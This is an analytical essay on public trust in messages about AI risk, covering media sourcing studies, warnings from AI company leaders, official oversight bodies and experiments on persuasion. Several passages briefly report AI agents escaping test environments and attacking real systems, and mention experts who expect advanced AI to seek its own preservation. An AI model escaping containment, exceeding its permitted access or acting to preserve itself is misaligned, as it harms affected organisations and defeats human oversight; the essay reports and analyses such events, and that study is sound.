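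Party ownership is least settled on catastrophic risk. About eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority, and AP-NORC found similar shares in both parties. In Newsweek's ratings, the parties in Congress were also close on safety, regulation and national security. Republicans could benefit if voters see an AI that escapes human control as a threat to national defence, while Democrats could benefit if voters see it as the result of a company putting profit before safety. The polls on party trust asked about AI in general, so they can't show which view is more common.

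Democrats are now trying harder to claim AI. Mills and Curi report an analysis of 21 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028, whose posts on X about technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. Technology also became the second most common subject of their press releases, though these concentrated on data centres and phone bans in schools. A non-profit that wants tighter technology rules commissioned the analysis, and its American director thinks the Democrats are taking "a meaningful advantage". Republicans are divided between Trump, who supports the industry, and voters who worry about it. Some Republican politicians, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have argued for state regulation.

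A few Democrats did campaign on the larger danger. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also tied AI to jobs and affordability, so his victory doesn't show that voters chose him because of the ban.

Public First tried to keep the issue from belonging to one party by helping candidates in both. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, so the candidates it helped elect to the next Congress are mainly Democrats. Republican voters may therefore hear about the danger mostly from politicians they oppose, as they did when Al Gore warned about climate change.

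## Who speaks about AI risk in the news, online and in government

Newspaper readers hear about AI more from business people and scientists than from politicians. Since September 2026, some of the starkest warnings have come from the heads of AI companies.

### Whom reporters quote

The best-known study of AI news, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, dates from 2018 and analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. The institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives the same figure as a share of individual sources rather than of articles. Nearly 60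 per cent of the articles studied were about companies' products and announcements, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers over the two years up to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coders read 1,588 articles and noted who offered each interpretation of AI. Journalists offered 63 per cent of the interpretations. Of the rest, business people offered 36 per cent, scientists 31 per cent and politicians 9 per cent.

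Zai and colleagues also used software to count the people and organisations in the news coverage. Politicians were the largest group, at a third of the total. The software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, so a minister who opened a laboratory could count as a voice on AI without having said anything about it.

Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, identified 1,247 speakers quoted in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Scientists had caught up with business people, and each group made up about 30 per cent of the speakers. But the scientists often talked about ethics and social effects. Of the speakers the researchers counted as experts, about 41 per cent had experience developing AI, while only 20 per cent contributed research-based knowledge of how it works. Readers therefore got fewer independent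 assessments of the technology than the number of scientists suggests, although the researchers caution that their coding of expertise was only moderately reliable.

Two other studies found that people from industry were by far the largest group of commentators. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 per cent of the people the *New York Times* quoted on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) examined 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Chief executives made up 30 per cent of the main commentators and other senior executives 25 per cent. Campaign groups and think tanks made up 3 per cent, and online creators another 3 per cent.

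| Study | Coverage | Business | Scientists or academics | Politicians or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | 33% | Just over half the business share | A sixth of the business share |
| Zai and colleagues, without journalists | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–22 | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, 2022–24 | 30% | 30% | 12% |
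| Barakat | *New York Times*, early 2024 | 67% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, early 2026 | 55% | 14% | 22% |

Business people outnumbered academics by nearly two to one in 2018 and by about four to one in 2026, but none of the later studies repeated the 2018 method, so we can't conclude that industry has doubled its lead. Sanchis works for CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises companies on their reputations. She puts chief executives at "almost half" of the voices in her summary but at 30 per cent in her chart. The safest conclusion is that industry is still at least as prominent as any other outside group, and that scientists sometimes match it.

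These studies also count everyone who talks about AI, so an executive who promises higher productivity counts the same as one who warns of extinction. The choice of speaker seems to affect the tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious about AI, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* similarly reports that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers were more critical between 2020 and 2023 than earlier researchers had assumed.

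In the United States, right-leaning news outlets stress the misuse of AI, while left-leaning ones stress its social, economic and environmental harms, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Their readers can therefore agree that AI is risky but worry about different things.

### Company leaders

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, joined hundreds of scientists and others in signing a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI (CNN, 2023). In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay on dangers such as biological attacks and AI-enabled dictatorship. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him listing AI companies among the dangers, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. Quartz pointed out that his warning came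 from a position funded by venture capital.

By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

The warnings reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), though one person may have viewed it several times. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Many people took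 this for either a blunder or "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a company valuation of up to $2 trillion.

On 12 September Amodei and Altman called for AI development to slow down. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

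ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Amodei's proposal that companies give outside evaluators offices, access badges and laptops so that they can watch safety work from the inside. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also thought the most feasible agreement between governments was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still.

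These leaders claimed the risk in full, though they said they couldn't carry out the plan without their rivals and governments. Their claim rests on inside knowledge of models that nobody outside their companies has used.

The interests of AI companies that warn about AI are harder to judge than those of a chemical manufacturer who admits that a product is dangerous. A slowdown in AI development could cost them sales, but it could also hold back newer competitors. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also, in a way, advertising it. Costly actions are better evidence of sincerity than essays. OpenAI said it would put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That is some evidence of sincerity, although a company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

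### Scientists, campaigners and the Pope

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. He left Google in 2023, so he is not speaking for an employer. Other scientists are harder to separate from the industry. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board in the same week that Coxon's post spread. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

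Coxon, Christiano and Amodei had all worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Goldman made this point about experts who learn from each other. The three may still have reached the same view because they saw the same evidence. Their percentages don't come from a shared calculation, and Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

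American senators heard from a similar mixture of people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. The three witnesses at the first hearing were Altman, Gary Marcus and an executive from IBM. Marcus is a retired New York University professor, and the researchers classed him as belonging to both academia and the technology industry. Counting him as an academic makes the debate look more independent than counting him as part of the industry. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* had raised the same problem about the academics who appear in AI news.

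Campaign groups claim to speak for people who have no product to sell. They appear little in the news, but they can affect whom reporters call. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In April, German newspapers quoted developers and people discussing ethics more often than ordinary chatbot users, reversing the earlier pattern. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter contributed to the change, which didn't last.

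The groups also disagree about what the problem is. Gage sorts American AI politics into six factions. The safety faction, which includes Public First, thinks advanced AI itself could be catastrophic. The faction she calls AI Populists, which includes Guardrails Alliance, thinks the problem is who controls the technology. In Gusfield's terms, the two factions are competing to own different public problems. A law that made AI safe but left it in the hands of the same few companies would satisfy the safety faction much more than the AI Populists.

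Pope Leo XIV claims moral authority rather than technical knowledge. He has warned about AI's dehumanising effects and AI-directed warfare. Sanchis counts these warnings among the high-profile interventions of early 2026. People who objected to GM food on moral grounds didn't need a risk estimate to reach their view, and the Pope's audience may not need one either. But he can't tell them whether a particular model is safe, and news coverage of his warnings doesn't show how many Catholics changed their minds.

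### Creators and chatbots

Studies of newspapers miss most of what creators say, because creators publish on their own channels. Creators often give company leaders a platform. Sanchis found that AI had become a popular subject on leading podcasts and that chief executives used them to present it positively. Listeners who prefer podcasts because they distrust corporate spokesmen may therefore hear the same people for longer, with fewer interruptions. Coxon's post shows that one person can reach a huge audience without a podcast, a newspaper or an official position, at least when journalists and a senior colleague then pick it up.

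People can now ask a chatbot about the dangers of AI. In a November 2025 poll described in GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, 37 per cent of Americans trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, while 31 per cent trusted the US government to do so. It is less clear how many people ask chatbots about AI risk. Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. Users mostly wanted information or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. Zu didn't count questions about AI risk, and the conversations came from people who had agreed to share them or had used public test sites.

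A chatbot is an odd authority on AI risk, because the company that built it has an interest in the answer. Chatbots with search also rely on what others have written. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined 366,000 citations and found that 9 per cent were to news, mostly from a small number of outlets. Someone who reads Amodei's warning in a newspaper and asks a chatbot whether to believe it may get an answer based on the same article, and so hear from one source twice. Millions of people who ask the same model may also get similar answers and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

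A chatbot's influence partly depends on whether people think it is neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among people first warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. If politicians persuade their supporters that a chatbot is biased against them, it could lose some of its influence over them on AI risk too, though the experiment didn't test that subject.

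### Official bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to a shared scientific account of AI risk. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It assesses the evidence but does not recommend policies. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report yearly. The United States was one of two countries that voted against their appointment.

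Several governments also fund institutes that test AI models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But these institutes have mostly tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them.

The European Union can compel companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of research.

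President Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

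The IPCC is a useful comparison because it became the accepted source on climate science for governments.

| Body | Mandate | Independence from companies | Public recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments created it and approve its summaries | Can study the climate without companies' permission | Reached the public slowly, mainly through journalists |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments commissioned it | Independent writers, with limited access to unreleased models | Main AI trust surveys didn't ask |
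| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution, over American opposition | Members serve personally, with the same problem of access | Main AI trust surveys didn't ask |
| National testing institutes | From their own governments | Publicly funded, but companies largely decide what they see | Main AI trust surveys didn't ask |
| European Commission | Law, with fines | Can demand access | Many people trust the EU on AI, but pollsters didn't ask if they knew of these powers |
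| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies hire their own auditors | Too recent for the main surveys |

Governments are less committed to the findings of the two scientific bodies than to those of the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, whereas members of the UN panel speak for themselves. They are freer to write what they think, but a government that dislikes the result can more easily say that it never agreed to it.

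Access is a bigger difference. A climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can test its unreleased model unless the company agrees or a law forces it to. Amodei's plan to give evaluators desks and laptops would help, but the company would still decide who gets access. Companies can also influence the officials who are supposed to check them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes 27 patterns by which AI companies can steer regulation toward their own interests. The patterns are drawn from news articles, so readers can use them to recognize attempts at influence but not to estimate how often those attempts succeed.

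There is almost no comparable data on how many people have heard of Bengio's report or the UN panel. Pollsters have asked people whom they trust, offering labels such as "international bodies" and "independent experts", but respondents can choose either without having heard of the report or the panel.

### Whether an authority is forming

The optimistic view starts from the fact that rival companies, scientists inside and outside them, and several governments now accept that advanced AI could be very dangerous. In 1983, American official bodies disagreed more than this about climate change. AI already has two international scientific bodies and a regulator that can impose fines, a power the IPCC has never had. If the auditors and the Commission do their jobs, the companies' statements will matter less because someone else will have checked them.

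But each new body can also add another account of the risk. A worried person who looked for the official account in December 2026 would find at least five. The company leaders want a slowdown, but Trump doesn't. The European Commission is preparing to investigate two of the companies whose leaders gave the warnings. The White House and the UN panel don't recognise each other as the place to settle the question. Campaigners disagree about whether the danger comes from the machines or their owners.

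Official bodies are starting to gain power over AI companies, most clearly in Europe. There is much less sign of an institution that ordinary people would recognise and turn to for an explanation, and none of the official bodies has much means of reaching the public directly. If a European investigation found that a company had lost control of a model, most people would hear about it from a journalist, a podcast or a chatbot, and they may well hear about it first from the company's chief executive.

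## Tests of AI warnings and of the people who give them

Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have tested how warnings about AI change people's views. Most of these tests compare different warnings, and very few compare different people giving the same warning. The results therefore show more about which dangers people respond to than about whom they believe.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

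Critics often argue that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

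The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no drop. But the third experiment included only Americans, while half of the second sample was British, so the study's title slightly overstates its evidence. The clearest result is that people thought immediate harms more likely than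 existential ones, whatever they had read.

Distraction could also happen without anyone changing their mind. A person can rate two dangers 8 out of 10, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding and regulators' attention an open question. Critics also argue that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. Researchers can't randomly assign news coverage to parliaments, so settling this part of the dispute will probably depend on records of what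 officials and funders did.

### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of which warnings about AI people find most compelling. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, ran the test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test used 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

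This method can rank messages but can't show whether any of them works. Even if all 18 would make a woman write to her representative, one would still come last. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about catastrophe after reading about it.

The ranking also depends on the wording of a few sentences. A single message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it did worst in every demographic group. Even jobs, the winning theme, might not mobilise many people. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility and not a matter for politicians.

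Trippenbach and colleagues think existential warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of anything similar. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't examine them. Some people object to the comparisons in these warnings. The 2023 statement on extinction ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes people who thought war and pandemics were much bigger issues. Those people might still have supported action on AI.

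An audience that chose to hear about extinction was more receptive. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour.

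Attendees twice estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

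These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and more than half of them put the risk at 40 per cent or higher before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered a similar question with 5 per cent. The event had no comparison group, the audience may have felt some pressure to agree, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The audience survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of curious newcomers, but it can't show how the talk would affect people who would never have gone.

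There is better evidence that stories make a difference. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons, through either one victim's story or statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the victim's story raised it more, apparently because it was more vivid. This puts people who warn about extinction at a disadvantage, because it has no victims yet.

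### Company leaders and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings from company leaders in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they heard it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds.

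In its late-July script, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Also in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked a real company (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, TIME). In August, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with a simple account of the incident, and the new script worked much better with both groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

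The focus groups can't establish that a real incident persuades people whom company leaders can't, though that may be true. The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to one script or the other. The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics less inclined to object. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't found very compelling, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

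Even if the other changes mattered less, Engagious removed the leaders and added the incident at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Suppose that 30 per cent of conservatives found the July script convincing and 60 per cent found the August one convincing. A third script, with neither the leaders nor the incident, would help to explain the difference. If 55 per cent found that script convincing, removing the leaders would account for most of the increase. If only 30 per cent did, the increase would be due to adding the incident.

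Participants still had to trust the script's account of the incident, which came partly from OpenAI's disclosure of something embarrassing about its own models. People tend to believe a company that speaks against its own interest, so conservatives who rejected Altman's warning may have accepted his company's admission.

Another of Engagious's findings may be more useful to politicians. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

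### Randomised tests of the messenger

Researchers have only begun to randomly assign who delivers a message about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the rest read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that stressed either the energy AI can save or the energy it uses. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

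| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes relative to the control group, which averaged 8.5. The text's argument had a large effect, but the messenger had very little. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger detectably changed only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be chance.

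This result resembles that of the European experiment on GM food, in which the source made very little difference. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger had an obvious stake in AI or belonged to a political party. Comparing a university scientist with Altman would be a much stronger test of whether the source matters.

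Toscano and Stone (2026), who work with the Institute for Family Studies, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute has publicly opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. Each person considered a candidate who was randomly assigned a party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three positions on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support, particularly among their own party's voters, when they backed laws that would make AI companies liable for harm to children, so Trump voters evidently did not regard such laws as a Democratic cause.

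However, people are poor at predicting their own votes, and protecting children is among the least controversial goals in AI policy. Also, the experiment measured support for candidates, and someone can vote for a Republican who wants to regulate AI without believing what he says about the danger.

Toscano and Stone also showed people quotations about AI with the speakers' names removed. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that the builders of AI should "cultivate moral discernment", 44 per cent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32 per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's sentence is hard to disagree with, so the higher agreement doesn't show that he was the most persuasive speaker. Showing another group the same quotations with the names attached would have shown how much each name raised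 or lowered agreement.

No published experiment seems to compare how people respond to the same extinction warning when it comes from a company leader, an independent scientist and a politician from each party. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered to run from August to November 2026, varies which part of their identity people think about before they consider AI's consequences. It may help explain how AI becomes a partisan subject, but it doesn't vary who gives the warning.

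### When the experts disagree

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agree raised their support for beneficial uses of AI. A similar message about AI's dangers would be harder to write honestly.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations carried on as usual. The five they rated as most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks,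 the concentration of power, and false information. Five risks, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10 per cent even if people took practical steps to reduce them.

The experts also used a broad definition of catastrophe, which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The first two thresholds are equivalent only if a death counts as $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match and that experts may have had different harms in mind. A reader who sees "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" in a headline may think of extinction, when some of the experts may have been thinking of a financial crash.

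The estimates are hard to take literally. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower chance, but the calculation shows why their ratings are better for comparing risks than for forecasting.

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) notes that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, also a prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks: some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with a drive to preserve itself.

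The two camps overlap. Seventy-seven per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both.

The least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety research. Field thinks explaining the basic concepts of AI safety better would help, but the pattern may also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the people he invited replied, so his sample may not represent AI experts in general.

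A layperson watching this dispute is in the position of Goldman's novice. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 320 people in total. Participants read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. They trusted the scientist less when the critic worked in the relevant field. Whether the critic had a vested interest made little difference outside the student sample.

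Every article included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much trust a scientist loses by being contradicted at all. They also deliberately used neutral subjects, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights. But if the results apply to AI, the dispute over it is the kind that damages trust, because many of the people on both sides are experts in the field. Readers also paid little attention to vested interests, which is worrying because these are among the few things about an expert that readers can check.

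*Why do scientists disagree?* lists incompetence, bias, different methods and the difficulty of the question as ways people explain expert disputes. In surveys summarised by van Antwerpen and colleagues, people with less education were more likely to blame incompetence, while those with more education tended to blame bias or the complexity of the subject. People who thought they knew the subject well blamed only bias. If this also holds for AI, the people who follow the argument most closely may be the quickest to decide that the other side is dishonest.

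Disagreement may also weaken support for action. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* describes evidence that people who believe climate scientists disagree are less willing to support policies against climate change. Most Americans want more regulation of AI despite disagreement about it, perhaps because even experts who call the risks overstated often think those risks deserve attention.

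### Effects on public argument

An argument about whether AI is dangerous can easily turn into one about why someone says it is. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) observed that describing AI as immensely powerful supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money even if it frightens customers. Fundraising may well be part of the motive. But a company leader who exaggerates to please investors can still be right about the danger, so the motive is a reason to give the warning less weight, not to conclude that AI is safe.

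There is only indirect evidence that people now argue about speakers' motives instead of the risk. Engagious found that company leaders did not convince conservatives, but did not establish that this was because conservatives suspected the leaders' motives. Field describes the online debate as turning "tribal", with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist", but he didn't measure how common this was. Researchers could test for such a shift by counting how many posts discuss the evidence and how many discuss the speaker, before and after the warnings of September 2026.

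The evidence is firmer that people mean different things by "AI risk". In the Seismic Foundation's test, people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Experts who act together can also have different dangers in mind. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, found that they had a wide range of concerns.

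Worry about one danger of AI can spread to AI as a whole. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read that AI uses a lot of energy also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale.

The effect of this on public debate has to be inferred. A man who wants to stop a data centre, a mother who wants chatbots kept away from her son and a researcher who fears superintelligence can all tell a pollster that AI is dangerous. A politician could satisfy the first two without addressing the researcher's concern. But the three might also form a coalition, as very different groups did against GM soya. Engagious's participants supported the same policies despite their different worries.

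The idea that incidents now persuade people more than authority does has been partly tested. Ward's randomised experiment showed that a victim's story raises concern more than statistics do, and the focus groups suggest that a real incident can be persuasive. Neither made a controlled comparison between an incident and an authority. Most of the August participants hadn't heard of an incident that had been in the news for weeks, so someone still has to bring an incident to people's attention and explain what it means. Many people called this one a "warning shot", but its immediate damage was limited, which someone already optimistic could take as a sign that the danger is manageable.

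If people do mostly wait for incidents, they will take some risks more seriously than others for reasons unrelated to how large the risks are. When a model breaks out of a test, reporters have a date, a victim and a story. They have none of these when power gradually collects in a few companies, although the Delphi experts rated that among the five most severe risks. People would still have to rely on someone's word about a danger that gives no small-scale warning.
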